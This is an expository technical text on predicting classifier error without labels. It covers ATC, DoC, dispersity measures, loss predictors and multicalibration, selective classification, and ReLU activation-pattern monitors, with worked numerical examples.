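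Suppose a network gets 10% of its validation pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 0.95, and its average confidence on a new, unlabelled set is 0.88. The simplest estimator, average confidence, takes the mean of one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and predicts an error of 12%. It doesn't correct for the network already being 5 points too confident on the validation set. Difference of confidences (DoC) does, by adding the drop in average confidence to the validation error, which gives 10% + (95% − 88%) = 17%. DoC is right if the network is as overconfident on the new pictures as on the old ones, but overconfidence usually grows under a distribution shift.

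Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count inputs instead of averaging confidences. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled validation data, find the threshold for which the share of inputs below it equals the error rate. In the example, 10% of the validation pictures have a confidence below 0.62, so the threshold is 0.62.
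2. On the new data, count the share of inputs below the same threshold. If it is 23%, the predicted error is 23%.

ATC can accurately predict the total number of mistakes in a set and still misclassify many single pictures as right or wrong, because the inputs below the threshold are not necessarily the ones the network gets wrong. Of 1,000 validation pictures, 100 fall below 0.62, but perhaps only 60 of these are mistakes. Since the network makes 100 mistakes in total, the other 40 must lie above the threshold. The total is right because the 40 correct pictures below the threshold offset the 40 mistakes above it, and it stays right on new data as long as these two groups remain equal in size.

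Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is accurate in a simple model with one reliable cue, such as an animal's shape, and one unreliable cue, such as the background. In this model, the network errs only when the background suggests the wrong animal, and only pictures of this kind have predictions below the threshold. If 20% of the validation pictures have a misleading background and the network gets half of them wrong, the error is 10%, and ATC sets the threshold so that half of the misleading pictures fall below it. In a new set where 46% of the pictures have a misleading background, half of those pictures are wrong and half are below the threshold, so the true and predicted errors are both 23%. But if the reliable cue also becomes weaker in the new set, ATC predicts too few mistakes.

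Earlier attempts set the threshold by hand. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, counted a prediction as correct if its confidence exceeded 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, the true accuracy was 25%, but the three thresholds gave estimates of 10%, 8% and 7%. On natural photographs, the typical error was 1.5 points with a threshold of 0.7 and 7 points with 0.9. No threshold worked well for both tasks. ATC addresses this problem by fitting the threshold to each network.

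Deng and Zheng's own method used activations. They made thousands of altered copies of a labelled dataset, with new backgrounds and changes such as rotation, and measured the network's accuracy on each copy. They also computed each copy's Fréchet distance from the training set, which compares the means and covariances of the penultimate-layer features. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.91, so they used a straight line to predict accuracy from the distance. The line predicted 26% for the house numbers, which was almost exactly right. For one set of photographs, however, it predicted 80% when the true accuracy was 93%, while the plain threshold of 0.7 correctly predicted 93%.

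### How accurate ATC is

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on corrupted and newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on sketches, satellite photographs, microscope images of cells, product reviews, online comments and digits. They also used BREEDS, a group of datasets in which a network learns each broad class from some of its subtypes and is tested on others. The table gives the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of these tests. All three methods use temperature scaling, and ATC uses entropy as its score.

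| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

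ATC is the most accurate in every row, but its errors on new subtypes are large. An estimate that is off by 18 points would be of little use in deciding whether to keep a classifier in service. Garg and colleagues also prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift without further assumptions.

Temperature scaling cut the error of average confidence on corrupted ImageNet from 24.6 to 8.5 points. It mattered much less for ATC, and on this test it raised the error from 2.6 to 4.9 points. A smaller effect is expected because ATC uses only the position of new inputs relative to the validation inputs. A single temperature can hardly change that order, and with two classes it can't change ATC's estimate at all.

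Kalita and Singh found a similar advantage on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the mean error was 4.9 points for ATC and 9.1 for average confidence. The advantage shrinks or disappears when one can use labelled examples of shifted data to fit a straight line from each score to accuracy. Chen, Zhang and Song ran a test of this kind on 40 variants of CIFAR-10 in *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data*. The typical error was 7.8 points for ATC and 7.0 for average confidence on one network, and 8.1 and 8.7 on another. ATC's main strength is probably that it puts confidence on the right scale without labelled examples of a shift.

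### Scoring each picture before averaging

Chen, Zhang and Song estimate a classifier's accuracy on a dataset by predicting whether it classifies each picture correctly. Their method, which won a public competition in 2023, describes each picture with six numbers. Two are the entropy of the network's output and whether the network's confidence exceeds the ATC threshold. Three measure the picture's pixel variance, pixel entropy and blur. The sixth is the Fréchet distance between the whole test set and the training set. A small second network turns the six numbers into a probability that the prediction is correct, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

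The second network needs many labels. It was trained on 1,000 altered, labelled versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. On the 40 other datasets, its typical error was 3.2 points for one classifier and 3.7 for the other, compared with 5.0 and 6.0 for a straight line fitted to the Fréchet distance alone.

These figures look like good news for per-sample estimates, but most of the gain has another source. When Chen and colleagues added the inputs step by step, the typical errors changed as follows:

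| Inputs to the second network | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| + ATC threshold | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| + Fréchet distance | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| + three pixel measures | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The Fréchet distance accounts for the largest improvement on the first classifier, but it has the same value for every picture in a dataset. It can help the second network recognise a hard dataset, but it provides no direct way to distinguish pictures within that dataset. The pixel measures, which differ between pictures, helped a lot with the second classifier and slightly hurt with the first. All inputs except the Fréchet distance are rescaled by their lowest and highest values in the dataset, so a picture's score depends on the other pictures in the dataset. Chen and colleagues report errors only for whole datasets, so their results don't show how well the method ranks pictures.

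### Adding the mix of predicted classes

Under distribution shift, a network sometimes confidently assigns nearly every input to the same class, and average confidence can't reveal this failure. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine confidence with dispersity, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

Average confidence does not reflect how a network's predictions are spread across classes. If a network is completely certain about each of 300 pictures, its average confidence is 1 whether it predicts 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 foxes or 300 cats. A measure called information maximisation distinguishes the two cases. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the first case, the average prediction is one third for each class, so the measure is ln 3 − 0 ≈ 1.10. In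 the second case, it is 0.

Another combined measure is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of a table of predicted probabilities. The table has a row for each picture and a column for each class, and its singular values measure how strongly it varies in independent directions. The sum is then divided by its highest possible value, which gives 1 for the balanced predictions and 0.58 for the 300 cats. It would give 0.33 if the network assigned every class a probability of one third for every picture. The measure is therefore high only when the predictions are both confident and varied.

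Deng, Tu and colleagues compared 12 measures on corrupted and natural shifts of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of 200 bird species. For each classifier, they fitted a straight line between the measure and the true accuracy on many test sets. Averaged over all classifiers, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy for the nuclear norm, 96% for information maximisation, 89% for ATC, 86% for average confidence and 80% for average energy. For one bird classifier, it explained 99% for the nuclear norm and 46% for ATC. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on images with simulated 3D effects such as fog and camera movement, at 98.5% compared with 97.5%.

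The comparison slightly favours the nuclear norm, because it needs labelled test sets to fit the line, while ATC estimates the error rate directly. The nuclear norm also became unreliable when the classes really were unequal in size, starting when the rarest class had less than 40% as many pictures as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC remained closely related to accuracy even then. Dispersity can only be calculated for a set of predictions, so it can't identify which of the 300 supposed cats are foxes.

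### Radar and the cost of a wrong mix

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, also use the mix of classes, but compare it with the mix in the training data. Their networks classify radar echoes as coming from a target, such as a ship or a buoy, or from the sea surface. The echoes change with the waves, and nobody labels them while the radar is running.

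Zang and colleagues explain why average confidence tends to predict too few mistakes. It estimates the number of mistakes by adding up one minus the network's probability for each echo's predicted class. Because the predicted class is the one with the highest probability, no other choice of labels could give a lower total. Their own method considers only assignments that give the labels the same proportions as in the training data. Among these, it chooses the one with the lowest total, again adding up one minus the network's probability for each echo's assigned label.

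Suppose half of the training echoes came from targets, and the network now gives each of ten new echoes a probability of 0.9 of being sea. Average confidence predicts an error of 10%. The new method has to match the training proportions, so it labels five echoes as sea, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and five as targets, with a penalty of 0.9 each. The predicted error is the average penalty, 50%, which is correct if half of the new echoes come from targets. A variant counts the echoes whose penalty exceeds a threshold fitted to validation data, as ATC does with confidence.

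The data were 71 recordings made off the Chinese coast over three days, in calmer and rougher seas. Zang and colleagues trained detectors on each of eight recordings and tested each detector on the other 70. They averaged the estimation errors so that recordings with high and low true error rates counted equally. With two classes, the mean estimation error was 32 points for average confidence, 31 for DoC, 27 for ATC, 3.8 for the new method and 2.2 for its variant. With five classes, these errors rose to 38, 35, 32, 9.5 and 6.2 points respectively.

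ATC's errors here are several times larger than on most of the image datasets, partly because the averaging gives extra weight to recordings on which the detector did very badly. The new method avoids these errors by assuming that class proportions stay the same. If only one of the ten echoes came from a target, the true error would be 10%, but the method would still predict 50%. Even when the proportions are right, the method can't identify which five echoes the network has missed, because all ten have the same output.

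## When can anything beat the classifier's own estimate of its loss?

A method would need information beyond the radar network's output, such as its hidden activations, to find the five targets the network missed. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a method using such information can beat the classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the information also reveals errors in the classifier's probabilities. Anyone who can predict the loss better could therefore use the same information to improve the classifier.

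### The estimate to beat

The theory covers two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a classifier that gives each input a probability p of having label 1. The loss must be proper, meaning its expected value is lowest when p equals the true probability. Cross-entropy and the squared loss (y − p)², where y is the label, are both proper. The example below uses squared loss because the arithmetic is simpler. The theorem also assumes that losses stay between 0 and 1, so applying it to cross-entropy requires keeping p away from 0 and 1.

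For squared loss, the self-entropy estimate is p(1 − p). If p is right, the label is 1 with probability p, giving a loss of (1 − p)², and 0 with probability 1 − p, giving a loss of p². The expected loss is therefore p(1 − p).

The advantage of a loss predictor is the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate minus the mean squared error of the loss predictor, both measured against the actual losses. A positive advantage means the loss predictor is better.

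Suppose a classifier gives label 1 a probability of p = 0.8 on every input. The label is always 1 for half the inputs, and it is 1 in 60% of cases for the other half. One hidden unit is active for the first half and inactive for the second.

| Hidden unit | True rate of label 1 | Classifier's p | Self-entropy estimate | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
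| Inactive | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The loss is 0.04 when the label is 1 and 0.64 when it is 0, so the expected loss in the second group is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. The self-entropy estimate is right on average, but it is 0.12 too high for the first group and 0.12 too low for the second. A loss predictor that uses the hidden unit can return 0.04 and 0.28 for the two groups. Its mean squared error is 0.0432, compared with 0.0576 for the self-entropy estimate, so its advantage is 0.0144. The predictor removes only a quarter of the error because the labels in the second group are still random.

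This classifier would pass an ordinary calibration check, since 80% of all inputs do have label 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that predicting the average label for every input always gives a calibrated predictor. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires the probabilities to be right within many subgroups, and this classifier's probabilities are wrong in both subgroups here.

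### The theorem and its two lemmas

Multicalibration error depends on a chosen set of weight functions, each of which gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. Each function has an average value of (y − p) × weight over all inputs, and the multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of these averages. If a function gives weight 1 to one subgroup and 0 to all other inputs, its average is the mean value of y − p in that subgroup times the subgroup's share of the inputs.

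The theorem takes its weights from loss predictors. Let d(p) be the loss for label 1 minus the loss for label 0, which is 1 − 2p for squared loss. Each loss predictor f in a family F then supplies the weight function

weight = (f − self-entropy estimate) × d(p).

With these weights, Theorem 4.1 of Gollakota and colleagues states that

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

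If some loss predictor in F has a large advantage, the classifier has a large multicalibration error. Conversely, if the classifier has such an error, some loss predictor in the slightly larger family F′ has an advantage. F′ contains every member of F, plus blends of those members with the self-entropy estimate.

In the example, d(0.8) is −0.6, so the weights are −0.12 × −0.6 = 0.072 for the first group and −0.072 for the second. The average of y − p is 0.2 in the first group and −0.2 in the second. The multicalibration error is therefore 0.2 × 0.072 = 0.0144, and the theorem gives 0.0072 ≤ 0.0144 ≤ 0.12.

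Both halves of the proof use one identity:

actual loss − self-entropy estimate = (y − p) × d(p).

For an input with label 0, the left side is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and the right side is −0.8 × −0.6 = 0.48. So the error in the estimated loss is the error in the probability multiplied by a number that depends only on p.

**From an advantage to a multicalibration failure.** Let δ be the loss predictor's output minus the self-entropy estimate, here −0.12 for the first group and 0.12 for the second. Multiplying out the squares gives

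advantage = 2 × average of [δ × (actual loss − self-entropy estimate)] − average of δ².

Since δ² is never negative, the first average is at least half the advantage. By the identity, that average equals the average of (y − p) × δ × d(p). The classifier therefore fails multicalibration for the weight function δ × d(p) by at least half the advantage. In the example, the advantage is 2 × 0.0144 − 0.0144 = 0.0144.

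Suppose a function δ, with values between −1 and 1, makes the average of (y − p) × δ × d(p) a positive number β. Adding βδ to the self-entropy estimate then gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β², because in the same expansion the first term is now 2β² and the second subtracts at most β². If the sum falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearer limit cannot increase the error.

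In the example, let δ be −1 when the hidden unit is active and 1 when it isn't. Then β is 0.12, and the new estimates are 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04 and 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. These are exactly right, and the advantage is 0.12² = 0.0144. A small failure guarantees only a very small advantage. For example, a β of 0.01 guarantees 0.0001.

By this result, a loss predictor that uses p alone can beat the classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. A predictor that also uses the input or the activations can do so only if the classifier fails multicalibration for weights that depend on the same information.

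Estimating the average loss over a whole dataset requires less than estimating the loss on a single input. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) studies loss outcome indistinguishability, a condition under which losses computed with labels drawn from the predictor's own probabilities match the real losses on average, for a chosen family of loss functions. This condition is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with correct averages under weights that depend on the input.

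### Correcting the classifier instead

We need labelled examples to learn that the hidden unit signals a lower loss, and the same examples would show that p should be 1.0 when the unit is active and 0.6 when it is not. The corrected classifier still predicts label 1 for every input, so its accuracy stays at 80%, but its mean squared loss drops from 0.16 to 0.12. Its self-entropy estimates are now 0 and 0.24, which are correct for the new probabilities, so a loss predictor using this unit cannot improve on them. The ranking also improves, with AUROC rising from 0.5, when all the confidences were 0.8, to 0.81.

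For squared loss, correcting the classifier reduces its mean loss by at least as much as the best loss predictor's advantage over the classifier's own estimate. Let p be the classifier's probability of label 1, and let q be the true rate of label 1 among inputs with the same available information. The best predictor's advantage is the average of (1 − 2p)² × (q − p)². Replacing p with q lowers the mean loss by the average of (q − p)², which is at least as large because (1 − 2p)² is at most 1. In the example, the advantage is 0.0144 and the reduction in loss is 0.04.

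So if a classifier is trained well enough, a loss predictor can do little better than the classifier's own estimate. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a version of this for corrections built from a limited family of functions. Each correction adds to p a multiple of a function from the family, and both the function and the multiple may depend on the value of p. If no such correction lowers the mean squared loss by more than e, the multicalibration error for that family is at most √e. For example, if no correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, the multicalibration error is at most 0.01.

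In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) corrected the probabilities given by six pretrained language models on 14 datasets for detecting hate speech. They divided each model's feature space, usually the penultimate layer, into regions, and replaced the model's probability for each text with the observed rate of hate speech among texts with a similar probability in the same region. This led to better decisions than ordinary recalibration did. Fine-tuning the last layer, or training a new model on the features and the old output, improved decisions more but took far more computing time. One such new model, made of boosted decision trees, took about ten million times as long as the simplest recalibration.

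### The blind spot at 0.5

At p = 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 whichever label is correct. The self-entropy estimate is also 0.25, so it is exactly right even if every label is 1. The same is true of cross-entropy, where the loss is 0.69 for either label. In the theorem, d(0.5) is 0, so every weight is 0 there and errors in the probability don't affect the result. No loss predictor will therefore have an advantage over a classifier that gives 0.5 to every input, even if those probabilities are badly wrong.

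The best possible advantage is also much smaller when the classifier's probability is near 0.5. If the classifier gives 0.6 to two equally large groups whose true rates are 0.8 and 0.4, its probabilities are off by 0.2, as in the first example, but the best possible advantage is only 0.0016, a ninth of what it was at p = 0.8.

These are often the inputs where a better probability would help most. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues prove that, for a given spread of true rates among inputs given the same probability, the potential harm from bad decisions is greatest when that probability is at the decision threshold, which is 0.5 if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

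The 0–1 error does not have this blind spot. Suppose the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 in two groups where its true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and predicts label 1 for both. The classifier's own estimate of its error rate is 0.5 for each group, but the true error rates are 0.1 and 0.9. An activation that differs between the groups would be very useful for failure prediction, even though it is useless for predicting the squared loss. Gollakota and colleagues suggest that anyone using loss prediction to check a classifier try several proper losses with blind spots at different probabilities.

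### Tests on two tabular datasets

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on records of credit card clients, some of whom defaulted, and on records from a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of classifier: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks with three hidden layers. Then they trained four kinds of regression model to predict each classifier's squared loss from the input features and the classifier's probability, but not its activations.

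The experiments measured calibration error in 13 subgroups of the credit data and 15 of the marketing data, defined by attributes such as education and occupation, and took the error in the worst subgroup as the multicalibration error. The larger a classifier's multicalibration error, the more the loss predictors improved on its own estimate of its loss. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the improvement was also larger in the worse-calibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within subgroups.

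The results agree with the theorem, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from knowing the input. Naive Bayes and support vector machines tend to be miscalibrated overall, and a loss predictor can correct for that using only the classifier's probability. Suppose the classifier in the first example gave 0.9 to every input instead of 0.8. A loss predictor that used the hidden unit could then gain an advantage of 0.032, but a constant estimate equal to the average loss would gain 0.0064 of that. A test of what activations add should therefore compare a loss predictor that uses them with a recalibrated self-entropy estimate.

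### When activations can help

A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain information that the input lacks, but they can make the input's information much easier to use. For example, whether a photograph shows a painting or a real scene is a complicated function of its pixels, but it may be a simple function of the penultimate features. Gollakota and colleagues note that activations matter less as the loss predictor becomes more powerful, because a powerful enough one could compute them itself. But a hospital that uses a network to screen X-rays may also have outside information, such as the patient's history, that no predictor could compute from the image.

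The theorem suggests that if a network is well trained and calibrated, its activations should add little to its own loss estimate on data like its training data. The same reasoning applies to loss-prediction outputs trained together with a classifier, because a large advantage over the classifier's own estimate at the end of training means that the classifier could still improve. Shin and Kim likewise find that much of the information in distances between activations is already in the MSP.

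*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) provides more direct evidence by measuring grouping loss, the part of a classifier's loss that comes from giving the same confidence to inputs with different true rates. In the first example, the total loss is 0.16, of which 0.04 is grouping loss, 0.12 comes from the randomness of the labels, and none comes from miscalibration.

Their method has three steps:

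1. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence.
2. Within each bin, use half of the labelled images to fit a decision tree that divides the penultimate features into regions with different shares of correct predictions.
3. Use the other half to measure how much these shares really differ.

They then subtract the differences expected by chance and those caused by the range of confidences within a bin. The result is a lower bound, because true rates may still differ between inputs in the same region.

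They applied it to 15 networks trained on ImageNet. On the ordinary ImageNet validation pictures, they found little or no grouping loss. On corrupted pictures, and on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on, most networks had a substantial grouping loss. Even after recalibration had corrected its average confidence, one network was still clearly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on five new topics, but showed no sign of it on the five it was trained on. Since the method gives only a lower bound, these results can't rule out a small grouping loss on familiar data.

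Activations therefore seem most useful after a distribution shift, but they are also harder to use there. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux needed labelled pictures from ImageNet-R to find the regions with too many mistakes. The theorem also concerns a single distribution, and learning a good loss predictor takes labelled data from that distribution. A loss predictor trained on old data can do worse than the self-entropy estimate on new data. If the true rate became 0.8 in both groups of the first example, the predictor's estimates of 0.04 and 0.28 would be wrong and its advantage would be −0.0144. A label-free method has to assume that the activations that signalled mistakes before the shift still signal them afterwards.

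### From loss prediction to ranking

The advantage measures squared error, whereas many users need a ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, by Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, connects the two. A selective classifier makes a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. If it accepted all its correct predictions first, its accuracy at coverage c would be 1 for c ≤ a and a/c for c > a, where a is its overall accuracy. The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage, and this gap's average over all coverages is the excess AURC.

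Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- label noise, meaning that the input does not determine the label
- approximation error, because the model is too simple for the task
- ranking error, because the confidence scores put inputs in the wrong order
- statistical noise from a limited number of test examples
- practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

The first example shows how label noise and ranking error differ. A classifier that gives 0.8 to every input can only accept predictions at random, so its accuracy is 0.8 at any coverage. At a coverage of 0.8 the ideal accuracy is 1, so the gap is 0.2. Ranking by the hidden unit would accept all of the first group and 60% of the second, for an accuracy of 0.85, so ranking error accounts for 0.05 of the gap. If the labels in the second group are random, no ranking can remove the other 0.15. At a coverage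 of 0.5, the whole gap is ranking error, because ranking by the unit would accept only inputs from the first group.

Ranking error is the part that activations could reduce without changing the predictions. Rabanser and Papernot use a theorem of Gollakota and colleagues to argue that ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage) at every coverage, where the advantage is that of the best loss predictor for 0–1 error. Their proof omits a division by the coverage, so the bound fails when coverage is low. Suppose the classifier is right with probability 1.0 on 1% of inputs and 0.6 on the rest, but gives every input the average confidence, 0.604. The best advantage is about 0.0016, so the bound is about 0.06. But at 1% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept only the inputs that the classifier always gets right, and the ranking error is about 0.40.

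For a classifier that ranks inputs by its own confidence, the bound holds if one divides by the coverage inside the square root, giving √(2 × advantage / coverage). A small advantage guarantees a good ranking when the classifier accepts most inputs, but much less when it accepts few.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested how much activations could improve the estimate. They trained residual networks on 80% of the training pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 196 car models. After each epoch they used the other 20% to train a small network that predicted mistakes from the 512 features in the penultimate layer. They compared its squared error on test pictures with that of one minus the MSP.

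The advantage hardly changed during training on CIFAR-10. It grew considerably on CIFAR-100, both for the ordinary MSP and after temperature scaling, and it grew even more on the car images. For ensembles of five networks, it stayed near zero on all three datasets, and the ensembles' averaged probabilities also ranked mistakes better.

These results suggest that the penultimate features contain usable information about mistakes on harder tasks, even without a distribution shift. But Rabanser and Papernot report only the change in advantage since the first epoch, so a value near zero does not show that the advantage itself was zero. Squared error can also fall because the estimates are closer to the right size, even if they rank the inputs no better. Overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the advantage also grew after temperature scaling.

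## Are inputs with rare activation patterns misclassified more often?

The penultimate features in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments are lists of 512 numbers. A much cruder record of how a network processes an input lists only which ReLU units are on, meaning that they output a positive number, and which are off. If an input switches on a combination of units that the training data rarely or never switched on, the network's prediction for it may well be less reliable.

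### Regions and patterns

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU units. Unit A computes x + y − 1, unit B computes x − y, and the network outputs 2A + B after setting negative values of A and B to zero. The lines x + y = 1 and x = y cut the plane into four regions:

| A and B | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x + y > 1 and x > y | 3x + y − 2 |
| 10 | x + y > 1 and x ≤ y | 2x + 2y − 2 |
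| 01 | x + y ≤ 1 and x > y | x − y |
| 00 | x + y ≤ 1 and x ≤ y | 0 |

In a ReLU network of any depth, each region of input space has one on/off pattern and one linear function. Once we know which units are on, we can replace those units by their weighted sums and the others by zero, which leaves a chain of linear steps that is itself linear. So a network is a large collection of linear functions, and only some of them are used on the training examples.

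The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units whose state differs. It is 1 between 1100 and 1000, and 4 between 1100 and 0011.

M units have 2^M conceivable patterns, but not all of them can occur. For example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so three units with two inputs cannot produce all eight patterns. The training data may occupy far fewer. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the number of occupied patterns after training can be much lower than theory predicts, and uses that number in a bound on the dataset-level gap.

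### Error rates on unseen patterns

The most direct test is to compare error rates on seen and unseen patterns. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) did this in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, using a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each digit, they stored the activation patterns of the last hidden layer, which had 40 units, for all training images of that digit that the network classified correctly. When the network classifies a new image as a 7, their monitor gives a warning if no pattern stored for 7 is within a chosen Hamming distance of the new image's pattern.

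The network got 1.19% of the validation pictures wrong, or 119 in 10,000. The reported percentages correspond to these counts per 10,000 pictures:

| Largest distance allowed | Warnings | Mistakes among them | Error rate among warnings | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.7% | 16% |

The classifier misclassified 10.7% of pictures with an unseen activation pattern and 0.4% of all other pictures. The error rate rose with a pattern's distance from the nearest stored pattern, but the monitor caught fewer mistakes at greater distances. Even at distances above 2, most predictions were correct.

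Cheng and colleagues also built a monitor for stop signs, using 21 of the 84 units in a layer of a traffic-sign network. At the largest distance they tried, 54.5% of the predictions with warnings were wrong. The percentages fit 6 mistakes among 11 warnings in 240 pictures, so this figure is very uncertain. They did not compare the warnings with the MSP in either experiment, and the MSP might have found the same mistakes.

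Looking up exact patterns works only if the layer is narrow. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded the patterns of all ReLU units in a range of networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Except in very small networks, hardly any two training examples shared a pattern. We should therefore expect nearly every new picture to have an unseen pattern, so a warning based on unseen patterns would flag nearly all of them.

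Inputs with similar activation patterns tend to belong to the same class. He et al. classified MNIST digits by finding the training images with the most similar patterns and taking their most common label. Across five convolutional networks, this method classified 98.6% to 99.5% of digits correctly. So the distance from an input's pattern to the training patterns may be informative even when every test input has a new pattern.

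### Why one region is not enough

Ji and colleagues start from a standard bound on the error of a single linear function. If a region contains n training examples, then with probability greater than 1 − δ

expected error in the region ≤ training error in the region + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.1, the square root is 0.12 for 100 examples and 0.50 for six. For one example it is 1.22, which is too large to be informative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For an empty region it is infinite. Since most test inputs fall into empty regions, the bound would assign nearly all of them the same infinite risk.

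To fix this, they let each training example also count towards nearby patterns, with a weight that shrinks as the Hamming distance H grows. Suppose a layer has four units and the weight is exp(−H²/2). Six training inputs have the pattern 1100 and three have 1000, and two test inputs have patterns that never occurred in training:

| Test pattern | Distance to 1100 | Distance to 1000 | Total weight |
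|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1 | 2 | 6 × 0.607 + 3 × 0.135 = 4.05 |
| 0011 | 4 | 3 | 6 × 0.0003 + 3 × 0.0111 = 0.035 |

Dividing a pattern's total weight by the sum of the total weights of all 16 patterns, which is 38.5, gives its density. This is 0.105 for 1110 and 0.0009 for 0011. The new bound is

expected smoothed error ≤ smoothed training error + (1 / density) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of training examples in all regions together, here nine. The last term is inversely proportional to the density, so it is about 114 times larger for 0011 than for 1110. With δ = 0.1 it is 445 for 0011 and 3.9 for 1110. Both are far above 1, so neither guarantees anything about the error rate, but they do put the two inputs in an order. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and use it only for ranking.

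The smoothed training error spreads each training mistake over nearby patterns, and is scaled so that its density-weighted average equals the network's overall training error. It goes to zero for patterns far from the training data, unlike an average of the neighbours' errors. In the example, it would be only 0.008 at 0011 even if the network had misclassified all nine training inputs. The bound therefore relies on the density term to flag unfamiliar inputs. If the network makes no training errors, the smoothed error is zero everywhere and the bound ranks inputs by density alone.

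### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires a bounded error function and uses hypothetical datasets that have the same number of examples in each region as the real one, with each example drawn independently from its region's distribution.

A more serious assumption is that the network is fixed before the examples are drawn. Held-out examples would satisfy this, but the method uses the training set, and the network's weights were chosen to make errors on those examples rare. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore does not apply. This matters little for a ranking, which can be tested on new data, but it is another reason not to read the bound as an error rate.

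Smoothing also introduces a bias. If a network gets everything right in one region and half of the inputs wrong in the region next to it, the smoothed error mixes the two, even with unlimited training data, so it never converges to the true error of either region. Ji and colleagues defend the mixing by arguing that different regions use many of the same weights, so success in one is some evidence of success in its neighbours.

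The width of the weight function, which theory doesn't specify, determines how much evidence is mixed across patterns. With a function three times as wide, exp(−H²/18), the total weights in the example become 8.08 and 4.29, and the density term for 0011 is only 1.9 times that for 1110. A wider function gives support to the many patterns that have almost no evidence nearby, but it makes patterns harder to tell apart.

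### The method in practice

For real networks, Ji and colleagues simplify the method in two ways. They use the on/off pattern of the last ReLU layer only, so each pattern covers many linear regions of the full network. They also count every conceivable pattern of that layer, including those no input can produce, because nobody knows how to efficiently list only the ones that inputs can produce.

Counting all patterns makes the density easy to compute. In the four-unit example, every training input has one pattern at distance 0, four at distance 1, six at distance 2, four at distance 3 and one at distance 4, so each input spreads the same total weight of 4.28, and nine inputs spread 38.5. For a layer of M units, computing each input's total takes M + 1 terms instead of 2^M.

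The procedure then has three steps:

1. Record the last-layer patterns of the training pictures.
2. For each candidate width and δ, compute the bound for labelled validation pictures, and keep the pair that gives the highest accuracy among accepted predictions, averaged over many thresholds.
3. Compute the logarithm of the bound for each test picture and use it as the risk score.

The width matters much more than δ. Lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.001, the largest and smallest values tested, multiplies every picture's density term by about 3. This can change the pictures' order only by shifting the balance between the density term and the smoothed training error. For ResNet-50, the chosen width was usually 16. At that width, a training picture whose pattern differs in 16 units counts 61% as much as one with an identical pattern.

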